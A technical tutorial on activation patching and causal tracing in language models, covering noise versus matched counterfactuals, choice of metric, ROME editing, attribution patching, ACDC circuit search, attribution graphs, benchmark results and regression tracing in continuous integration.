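"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" uses a single prompt, "The Space Needle is in downtown", and runs the model on it three times. The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings, enough that the model will probably no longer answer "Seattle". The third run keeps the noise but restores the activation from the first run at one layer and position.

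Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. At the same position, restoring the outputs of the feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring those of the attention layers recovered only 1.6. Restoring activations near the end of the network at the prompt's last token also had a strong effect, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there.

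Meng and colleagues also restored the residual stream in earlier layers while holding the feed-forward layers at their noisy values for the subject's last token. The restored activations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which suggests that they work mainly through the feed-forward layers. They concluded that middle feed-forward layers retrieve a subject's properties and that attention later copies these properties to the end of the prompt.

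Some people still use "causal tracing" only for this noise-based version, while others use it for any systematic patching, so it helps to check which meaning a paper uses.

### Noise or a matched counterfactual

Noise is convenient because it works on any prompt, but it can damage parts of the network that have nothing to do with the question. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of facts, comparing noise with matched counterfactuals, such as replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Noise produced a clear peak in the feed-forward layers around layer 16, two to five times as high across their settings as the peak with matched counterfactuals. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, matched counterfactuals localized the effects more sharply than noise did.

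Zhang and Nanda found signs of damage from noise in GPT-2 small. In the Mary and John task, three late attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Adding noise to the second "John" split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. With a matched counterfactual prompt instead of noise, the heads worked as usual but copied the other name.

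The damage also affected the patching results. Restoring a group of earlier heads that guide the name movers gave a recovery of 1.04 with matched prompts but only 0.49 with noise. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative but recommend matched prompts wherever suitable ones exist.

The noise level matters too. Meng and colleagues reported that their results held under different noise settings. But Heimersheim and Nanda write that slightly weaker noise can leave the model able to give the right answer, in which case there is nothing to restore.

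Patching traces only the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of counterfactual determines what a map can show. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while swapping them in from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that handle which language the prompt is in. Neither map would show a part that behaves the same in both prompts, such as one that makes place names likely in general.

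Even within one sentence, the result depends on which words are changed. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", their head-by-head test with matched prompts found one of the three name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the test found all three. A team that tried only the first change could easily have concluded that the other two heads were unimportant.

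### Logit difference or probability

Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference. With only two candidates, raising the difference from −1 to 1 takes the probability of "Mary" from 27% to 73%, while raising it from 4 to 6 takes the probability from 98.2% to 99.8%. The head changes the logit difference by the same amount both times, but a map based on probability would show it as crucial in the first case and almost irrelevant in the second.

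Measuring effects by probability can also miss parts that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the counterfactual run, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average effect, which required a drop of about 0.027. One of the two heads known to oppose the right name caused a drop of only 0.022, so they missed it. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

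The metric affects conclusions about where a model handles facts. Zhang and Nanda used noise on GPT-2 XL and added up the effects over all layers. The last token of the subject had 1.74 times the effect of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times their effect when measured by logit difference. The special role of the last subject token, a central claim of Meng and colleagues, is therefore less clear on logit difference, the metric Zhang and Nanda recommend.

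But a patch can also raise the logit difference by damaging the model. In the example, the counterfactual run has a logit difference of −1. If a swap destroyed all information about the names, both would become equally likely, and the difference would rise to 0. The formula would then give a recovery of (0 + 1)/4 = 0.25, although the patch restored nothing. An experimenter can catch this by also recording the log-probability of each answer, because a real recovery makes "Mary" more likely, while damage mostly makes "John" less likely.

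Accuracy is a poor metric for exploring because it stays the same when a swap moves the logit difference from −1 to −0.1, which doesn't change which name the model rates more likely. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, since this takes almost no extra compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when the results conflict.

Swapping several layers at once can also make a map look sharper. Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring feed-forward layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring the layers one at a time and adding up the effects. For groups of 3, 5 and 10 layers, restoring them together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. A peak at "layer 15" in such a map therefore measures the effect of restoring the whole group of layers around it.

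### Restoring or corrupting

All the swaps so far restore a clean activation in the counterfactual run, which researchers call denoising. It is also possible to go the other way and put a counterfactual activation into the clean run, which they call noising even when no random noise is involved. The matching score is the share of the gap that the swap opens:

damage = (clean − patched) / (clean − counterfactual)

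These two tests can give opposite answers if the output depends on two parts, A and B. As with prompt tokens, the results depend on whether the model needs both parts or only one. In the table, the output is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run.

| Dependence | Restore A in the counterfactual run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts needed | Stays at 0 | Falls from 1 to 0 |
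| Either part suffices | Rises from 0 to 1 | Stays at 1 |

When the model needs both A and B, restoring only A doesn't change the output because B is still wrong. When either is enough, corrupting only A doesn't change the output because B still provides the answer. As the first row of the table shows, an unchanged output after a restoring swap doesn't mean that the relevant information is elsewhere in the network, although *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, describes it as a sign of this.

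In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. With random words as the counterfactual, corrupting activations identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, while restoring them identifies only the neuron. Restoring the neuron is enough to recover "Prize" because its saved value already includes the results of the earlier steps, so high recovery doesn't mean the earlier parts are irrelevant.

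Using both tests gives more information than using either one alone. Suppose restoring a head raises the logit difference from −1 to 0.6, a recovery of 0.4, while corrupting the same head lowers it from 3 to 2.6, a damage of 0.1. One likely explanation is that another head compensates when this one is corrupted. Corrupting both heads together would test this.

### How a swap can mislead

Some misleading results come from putting the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, for example by replacing an activation with zeros or adding strong noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, points out that breaking a behaviour this way is uninteresting if the aim is to find the parts responsible for it. Matched prompts reduce the problem but don't remove it. In the patched run, one activation comes from a sentence that repeats "John", while the activations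 around it come from a sentence that repeats "Mary". No real sentence would produce that combination, so it helps to check that the effect appears with several counterfactuals.

Compensation causes the opposite problem by making important parts look unimportant. In GPT-2 small, for example, the backup heads hide the importance of the name movers. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which later parts of a model made up for about 70% of a lost contribution. At that rate, if a head normally adds 2.0 to the logit difference and is corrupted, later parts restore 1.4 and the experimenter measures a drop of only 0.6. Comparing this drop with the head's direct contribution to the logits can reveal the compensation.

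Parts of a model that oppose the right answer make totals hard to interpret. Suppose the helpful heads together add 5 to the logit difference and the opposing heads subtract 2, for a total of 3. A researcher who found only helpful heads worth 3 would appear to have explained everything, but would have missed the other helpful heads, which add 2, and all the opposing heads. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this an unsolved problem.

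Subspace patching, which replaces only one direction within an activation, can cause a subtler error by activating a path that normally does nothing. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and later layers use only the second. The first is 1 in the clean run and −1 in the counterfactual run, while the second is 0 in both. Copying the whole clean activation, (1, 0), into the counterfactual run doesn't change the output, because the second number is still 0.

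Now suppose the experimenter copies only the part of the activation along the direction (1, 1). The difference between the clean and counterfactual activations is (2, 0), and its component along that direction is (1, 1). Adding this to the counterfactual activation gives

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, a value it had in neither run, so the output changes. The model never used either number to tell the two prompts apart, but this change makes the direction look as if it carries the information the model uses. A simple check is to patch the whole activation as well. If patching the direction has a large effect and patching the whole activation has none, a dormant path is a likely cause.

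### Traced locations and the best places to edit

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, that should be a good place to change the fact. Meng and colleagues relied on this idea when they developed ROME, a method for editing a single weight matrix W in one feed-forward layer. Let k be the vector that W receives for "Space Needle", and v an output that makes the model answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle". ROME replaces W with

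Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which vectors are common, and the formula uses it to limit the effect on other facts. The method works well, and its success seemed to support the map that inspired it.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the tracing effect at a layer predicts how well an edit there works, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly, they measured the tracing effect at various layers and then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of the same layers. The tracing effect was often strongest at layers outside the range that editing methods normally use, but edits within that range still worked. Across all the edits, the tracing effect explained 1.6% of the variation in success, the choice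 of layer explained 94.7%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation in success on average. That left much more room for tracing to help, but it never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing and edit success was clearest, though still weak, when the edit had to work on a noisy prompt like those used in tracing.

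Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, that some of them happen to, and that an edit elsewhere can override what those layers contribute. They conclude that finding where a fact passes through the network is a different problem from finding the best place to change it, but not that tracing is wrong.

Later work mostly supports this distinction. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, using 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads that linear probes had picked out. With a simple edit that shifted the heads' outputs in a fixed direction, these heads worked far better than random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads often did just as well. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, 5 were each enough to match fine-tuning across the whole model,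 and none of the 5 had scored highly on the probes. Whether probes or patching picked out a location, a successful edit there is evidence for it only if equally well-optimised edits elsewhere fail.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about tracing single facts, because the layer identified changed with the wording. Tracing three wordings of the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris identified layers 16, 12 and 20, and tracing two wordings about the Space Needle identified layers 18 and 14. These are only five examples, but a team that wants to name one layer should at least test several paraphrases.

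Other results are more favourable to localisation. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing also worked well in many layers where tracing found little effect. These correlations compare the overall patterns of tracing effects and editing success across layers, so even the high one doesn't show that tracing can pick the best layer to edit for an individual fact, which Hase and colleagues tested.

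*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that choosing individual neurons to edit works better than earlier methods based on causal tracing, especially at leaving similar but unrelated facts unchanged, though the text becomes somewhat less fluent. That is a good reason to try finer localisation when editing a model. By Wang and Veitch's standard, however, better edits aren't enough to show that the model stores the fact in those neurons.

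### What a patching result supports

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about models into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first level is association, such as whether an activation predicts the answer. The second is intervention, or what happens on average when someone changes the activation. The third is what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Activation patching gives evidence at the second level, and only for the tested prompts.

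An average can hide large differences between prompts. A mean recovery of 0.5 could come from a swap that half restores the answer on every prompt, or from one that fully restores it on half the prompts and does nothing on the rest. Only the individual results show which happened, so they belong in the report alongside the average.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether patching can show that a part is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use corrupting swaps to test necessity. Joshi and colleagues require more, because they treat necessity as a claim about what would have happened on a specific input, which requires stating what else stays fixed. They still recommend testing in both directions as a practical step. For example, whether a name mover is necessary depends on whether the experimenter lets the backup heads respond or holds them fixed.

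Patching also can't show that a set of parts is the only one that performs the task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues repeated an automated search on the same model and task and found different sets of connections that worked equally well.

For the earlier example, a well-supported claim would be: "On 500 sentences of this form, restoring the residual stream at the second name after layer 6 raised the average logit difference from −1 to 2, compared with a clean value of 3." The experiment would not establish that "layer 6 stores the repeated name", because layer 6 could be passing on what earlier layers computed.

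## Automating the search for causes

Patching one part of a model at a time is exact but slow. A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 heads, so testing each on 100 prompt pairs takes 102,400 patched forward passes. Finding which parts pass information to which takes far longer. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its parts, counting the query, key and value inputs of each head separately. Testing them all on 100 pairs would take more than 3 million passes.

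Automated methods save work by estimating effects from gradients, discarding unimportant connections along the way, or both. They usually return a circuit, a subset of the model's parts and connections that can supposedly produce the behaviour without the rest.

### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effect of every swap at once. Let a be the output of one attention head in the counterfactual run, and M(a) the logit difference as a function of that output. The clean run gives the head a different output, a + δ. Swapping it in changes the logit difference by

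Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

If M is close to a straight line between the two values, its slope at a predicts the change:

Δ ≈ ∇M(a) · δ

Suppose a head's output has only two numbers, (0, 1.5) in the counterfactual run and (2, 1) in the clean run, so δ is (2, −0.5). If the gradient is (0.8, −0.4), the estimate is 0.8 × 2 + (−0.4) × (−0.5) = 1.8. The two runs in the earlier example differed by 4, so the estimated recovery is 1.8 / 4 = 0.45.

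One backward pass gives the gradient for every head. Each prompt pair needs a forward pass to save the clean activations, then a forward and a backward pass on the counterfactual prompt, so 100 pairs need 200 forward and 100 backward passes. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the whole map takes about 250 times less computation than exact patching.

The calculation is nearly the same as gradient times input for prompt tokens, except that it uses internal activations and compares them with their values in another run instead of with zero.

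### Where the straight line fails

The function f(a) = min(a, 1) rises until a reaches 1 and then stays flat. Moving a from 3 to 0 changes f by −1, but the slope at 3 is 0, so the estimated change is 0. Moving a from 0 to 3 changes f by +1, but the slope at 0 is 1, so the estimated change is +3. A map of estimated effects can therefore look quite different depending on whether the team restores clean activations or corrupts them.

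When an attention head gives one token almost all of its attention, the softmax function is nearly flat at that point, so a small change to the head's query has hardly any effect. Swapping the whole query could still redirect the head to another token.

Averaging the slope along the path improves the estimate, as it did for token attribution. Splitting the path from 3 to 0 into five equal steps gives midpoints at 2.7, 2.1, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3. The slopes there are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.4. Multiplying this average by the change of −3 gives an estimate of −1.2. With 50 midpoints the estimate is −1.02, and more steps bring it closer to −1.

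Doing this separately for each head would take far more computation than exact patching. Ten steps for each of 1,024 heads on 100 pairs would require about a million backward passes.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead add the next term of the Taylor series:

Δ ≈ ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as a changes. A second backward pass gives the product Hδ without computing all of H. For the earlier function f(x) = 2x − x², the slope at x = 1 is 0 and the second derivative is −2. The estimated change in f when x moves from 1 to 0 is therefore 0 + ½ × (−2) × (−1)² = −1, which is exact. The correction doesn't help with min(a, 1), because the second derivative at 3 is also 0. For large swaps, Zhang and Wang divide the path into several steps and correct the estimate at each one.

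They compared the estimates with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. The error is the average over the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Here are five of the 14:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
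| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The one-step correction more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M because the swap moved the activations too far for a single quadratic curve to approximate. The results for factual recall are more worrying, since the error was still between 32% and 64% after five steps in all five models tested. The counterfactual prompts in these tests contained a random token, which might make the swaps unusually disruptive. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the tests on comparing numbers also used random tokens and had smaller errors.

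Errors of this size can change which heads a researcher studies. In GPT-2 small, one head in layer 4 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Attribution patching still found 19 of the 20 most important heads for the name task, so the five-figure summary of a whole map can look good despite such errors.

Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score for each part, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first:

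R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M(a) · δ|

In 3,600 cases from Pythia-410M, flagging parts with R above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. This flagged 40% of all parts, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. With a lower threshold of 0.1, correcting only the flagged parts reportedly gives most of the benefit for 28% of the computation. This seems to save nothing with the one-step correction, because computing R already provides the second-order term.

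Exact patching seems the better choice for a short list of suspected heads. It takes one forward pass per head and prompt pair and has no approximation error.

### Pruning connections with ACDC

A ranking of heads doesn't show how they work together. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for a circuit by removing connections from the full model and testing the effect. It treats the model as a graph in which attention heads and feed-forward layers are nodes. An edge connects two nodes if the output of one reaches the input of the other through the residual stream.

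1. Begin with every edge in place, and choose a threshold τ.
2. Work backwards from the output. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with the value from the counterfactual prompt.
3. Measure how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the full model. The usual measure is the KL divergence, Σ P(t) log[P(t)/Q(t)], where P is the full model's distribution and Q the pruned model's.
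4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, remove the edge permanently, so that it carries the counterfactual value in all later tests. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Continue until every edge has had its turn. The edges that remain are the circuit.

A higher τ gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely. The circuit also depends on the order in which ACDC tests the edges. Suppose two edges carry the same information and either is enough. ACDC removes the one it tests first, because the other remains, and then has to keep the second. Reversing the order would leave the other edge in the circuit. Neither result is wrong, but a reader who saw only one of them might conclude that the missing edge plays no part.

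### Scoring every connection at once

Edge attribution patching replaces ACDC's thousands of tests with gradients. The residual stream is a sum, so a change in the output of node u changes the input of a later node v by the same amount. The score of the edge between them is

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂M/∂xᵥ

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u in the two runs and xᵥ is the input to v. The same few passes score all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring ones.

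This has the same problems as the straight-line estimate. A common remedy, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients, averaging the gradients over several mixtures of the two prompts' embeddings. Five mixtures are typical, so it takes about five times as much compute as the plain version, however many edges the model has. Another variant mixes the activations at each layer in turn, which multiplies the compute again by the number of layers.

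Averaging also helps with redundancy, as it does for prompt tokens. When either of two edges is enough on its own, the plain method may discard both, while EAP-IG can give each half the credit.

Some methods learn a circuit. They attach an adjustable weight to each edge and train the weights to preserve the model's original output with as few edges as possible. This accounts for interactions between edges, but it needs much more memory on large models.

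### Attribution graphs

Knowing that a feed-forward layer belongs to a circuit doesn't explain what it contributes. An attribution graph uses smaller units, features like those of a sparse autoencoder. (The graphs that Walker and Ewetz build between tokens have the same name but are a different method.)

Anthropic's version, published in March 2025, uses transcoders. A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes a feed-forward layer's input and computes a prediction ŷ of the layer's output y.

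The transcoders replace the feed-forward layers. For a given prompt, the software adds each transcoder's error, y − ŷ, as an "error" node, so the altered model's output exactly matches the original. It also fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt, which makes the paths between features linear. Feature i then contributes zᵢ × wᵢⱼ to the input of feature j, where zᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢⱼ is the total strength of the paths between them. The contributions add up exactly.

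For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a "Texas" feature might have an input of 2.0, of which 1.4 comes from a "Dallas" feature, 0.4 from a "state" feature and 0.2 from error nodes (these numbers are invented). The software calculates these contributions for all active features and removes the features with little influence on the answer. People then name and group the rest. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found such a path in Claude 3.5 Haiku, from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". They confirmed it by replacing the Texas features with California features in the model, which made it answer "Sacramento".

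That confirmation is essential because the transcoders may reach the right output by steps that the original model doesn't take. The graphs also leave a lot unexplained. Error nodes stand for computation that no feature accounts for. Features that stay at zero don't appear, even if the answer depends on their being inactive. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph can't show why a head attended to one token and not another. This leaves out most of what needs explaining in the sentence about Mary and John, since the name movers pick the right name by attending to it.

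In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own judgement, not a measured success rate. They wrote that even in the successful cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The open-source library circuit-tracer builds these graphs for open models of up to 14 billion parameters, as long as someone has trained transcoders for them, which is the step that takes the most compute.

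### Testing the methods on a benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, test a circuit by giving every edge outside it the counterfactual value. If m is the logit difference, the circuit's faithfulness is

f = [m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)] / [m(full model) − m(empty circuit)]

A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full model. Results could easily depend on the chosen size, so the benchmark tests ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It then summarises the curve in two ways, with k for the share of edges kept:

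CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR is higher for circuits that give the right answer more strongly, while CMD measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the full model's, so a lower CMD is better. A circuit that leaves out the heads opposing the right answer can have a faithfulness of 1.5, which raises its CPR but counts as an error of 0.5 in CMD. CMD is therefore the better metric for explaining what the model does.

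The benchmark covers the name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions. The four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model with a known circuit for the name task, which let them check whether each method ranks the true edges above the others. In the table, the first column is the AUC for that check (higher is better) and the rest are CMD:

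| Method | Known circuit | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, mixed prompts | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, mixed activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
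| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG with mixed prompts did best on average. But on the hard science questions, the closest thing here to a realistic task, plain edge attribution patching did slightly better, and the variant that needs more compute did much worse. Scoring whole nodes did badly in nearly every case. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, so these circuits reach the edge limit quickly.

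Surprisingly, exact patching was excellent on GPT-2 small but poor on Qwen, and it did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues say they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. Exact patching also measures each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when thousands of edges change together. So a method that estimates individual effects more accurately won't necessarily find better circuits, though Zhang and Wang report that their correction also improves faithfulness on this benchmark.

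In a shared task later in 2025, teams tried to beat these results on hidden test data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight circuit methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods, which lowered CMD from 0.03 to 0.02 on the name task in GPT-2 small and from 0.05 to 0.04 on the colour questions in Qwen. These tests left little room for improvement, and the team entered no results for the two larger models.

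Methods that worked well on one model often didn't work well on another. A method that scores whole paths through the network had a CMD of 0.02 on the names task in GPT-2 small but a much worse 0.57 on the same task in Qwen. Another team's method was among the best on most of the tests it was run on, but its CMD on the colour questions in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain edge attribution patching.

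Fast estimates can also fail on a new task. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied why seven models with up to 7 billion parameters make mistakes when closing nested parentheses in code. In early trials, edge attribution patching and similar approximations didn't produce reasonably faithful circuits. The researchers went back to exact patching, and tested only attention heads because including the feed-forward layers would have taken too much compute. They give no figures for the failed attempts, so we can't tell how bad the circuits were or whether EAP-IG with more steps would have fixed them. But because they checked faithfulness before interpreting the circuits, the failure didn't affect their conclusions.

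### How much circuits vary

A circuit found on one set of prompts may look different on another set from the same task. Bootstrapping can reveal this without new data. A team with 100 prompt pairs draws 100 of them at random with repeats allowed, recomputes every score, and does this many times. An edge that scores 0.30, 0.27 and 0.33 in three resamples is fairly stable, while one that scores 0.05, −0.04 and 0.02 could have either sign.

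One of the shared-task teams, Nikankin and colleagues, found that EAP-IG gave some edges a positive score in some samples, which suggests they support the right answer, and a negative score in others, which suggests they oppose it. Their method removes these edges before building the circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), by Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, analyses the variance of EAP-IG in detail. Later papers cite it as evidence that the scores vary widely across inputs and are unstable when the prompts or settings change.

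Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether such differences show that the model uses different mechanisms for different inputs. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with "D". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a control sample that followed normal token frequencies. They ran ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

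The circuits looked specialised because they had different edges in each band and were larger for rare tokens. But edges found in only one band also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also worked, which is further evidence that the model does the same computation for rare and common tokens.

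A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have found a real difference. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. The tests detected the difference in the six models where the researchers had already confirmed that the two rules used different parts. On the copying task, the tests could have missed an advantage smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy. They also wouldn't have detected specialisation within a single head or feed-forward layer.

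Some of the earlier confidence in circuits may come from lenient testing. Many studies measure a circuit's faithfulness with all of its heads' outgoing edges intact, including those the search removed. If ACDC keeps one of a head's 200 outgoing edges, for example, the test still includes the other 199. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

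They suggest running the search several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. To claim that two kinds of prompt use different mechanisms, a team should also run each circuit on the other kind of prompt and show that it does worse there, because comparing lists of edges isn't enough.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

All these tests use a finite set of inputs, so a circuit could pass them and still disagree with the model on the next one. In February 2026, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed how to prove agreement over a continuous range of inputs. For every input z within a distance ε of a chosen example, their method guarantees that

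|f_circuit(z) − f_model(z)| ≤ δ

To do this, they join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input. They pass this network to a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's output over the whole input range. A search much like ACDC then removes a part only if the verifier can prove that the circuit will still agree with the model. A further guarantee is that this agreement holds when the parts outside the circuit take any values they could have for inputs in a given range, not only zero or an average.

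A search that tests one part at a time can stop before it finds the smallest faithful circuit. For example, suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x from three parts. For positive x, the first two cancel and the output is x. Removing any one part changes the output, so the search keeps all three, even though the third alone would be enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and that their two guarantees together ensure this property under certain conditions. The search then ends with a circuit that contains no smaller faithful circuit, though a smaller one made of different parts may exist.

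They tested the method on image networks and compared it with an ordinary search that checks only sample images. The table shows how often the ordinary circuits stayed within the tolerance over the whole range of inputs. The certified circuits always do, because their search requires it.

| Images | Parts in the network | Ordinary circuit: parts | Ordinary circuit: within tolerance | Certified circuit: parts | Time to certify |
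|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runways | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

The ordinary search took less than a second. The certified search took much longer and produced circuits with a few more parts, but it removed a weakness that tests on sample images had missed in most of the circuits.

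However, each circuit's guarantee covers only small changes to three images. For the digits, no pixel could change by more than 0.01, and the circuit's logit for the right digit could differ from the model's by up to 2. When the researchers allowed pixel changes of up to 0.05, the certified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 31 parts, so they were hardly simpler than the network.

The largest network in these experiments had 72 parts, and none of the networks was a language model. Verification becomes much harder as networks grow, so verifying even GPT-2 small is still far from feasible. Text is also a problem because almost none of the points around a word's embedding correspond to words. A proof covering those points wouldn't show that the circuit still agrees with the model when "Mary" is replaced with "Susan".

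## Running causal traces automatically when a model changes

Software teams often run automatic tests on every proposed change before they accept it, a practice called continuous integration. A team that maintains a language model can add causal traces to these tests. For the Mary and John task, the team would store the effect of each name mover head in the current model, repeat the swaps on every new version and investigate large differences. The trace can show that a new version computes the same answers differently, which testing only the answers can't detect.

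### Which changes a trace can detect

A trace can detect a change only if the change affects the computation that the team traces.

| Change | Can a stored trace detect it? | Useful first check |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Yes | Paired log-probability probes |
| Quantisation | Yes, but a trace of only a few parts may miss the damage | Questions about rare facts |
| New inference engine | Only if the trace runs inside that engine | Log-probabilities from the engine |
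| New system prompt | Only if the traced prompts include it | Log-probabilities with the full prompt |

An inference engine is the program that runs the model for its users. Teams typically trace a model in a separate research library that lets them overwrite activations. If they load the same weights into the same library before and after switching engines, the two traces will match even if the new engine has a serious bug.

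A system prompt is a set of instructions that precedes the user's text. Changing it doesn't alter the weights, so a trace on prompts without it will stay the same. The team has to add the new text to both the clean and the counterfactual prompts, which keeps their lengths equal. This shifts later tokens, so it helps to label positions by role, such as "second name", instead of by number. The same applies to retrieved documents. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a frozen set of tests whenever the model, prompt template or retrieval ranking changes, and after major updates to the documents. Those tests check outputs, but the same triggers work for traces.

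Quantisation stores weights or activations with fewer bits to save memory and time. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, studied models with activations rounded to four bits. Patching on three models showed that the damage to retrieving information from the prompt passed through a few dozen attention heads. No single head or path carried it, so a check on two or three named heads could miss it. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 6–16% at the best-tuned settings, while accuracy on questions the models answered from memory fell by 10–23%. The lost facts were mostly rare ones, so the frozen prompts for a quantised model should include some rare facts.

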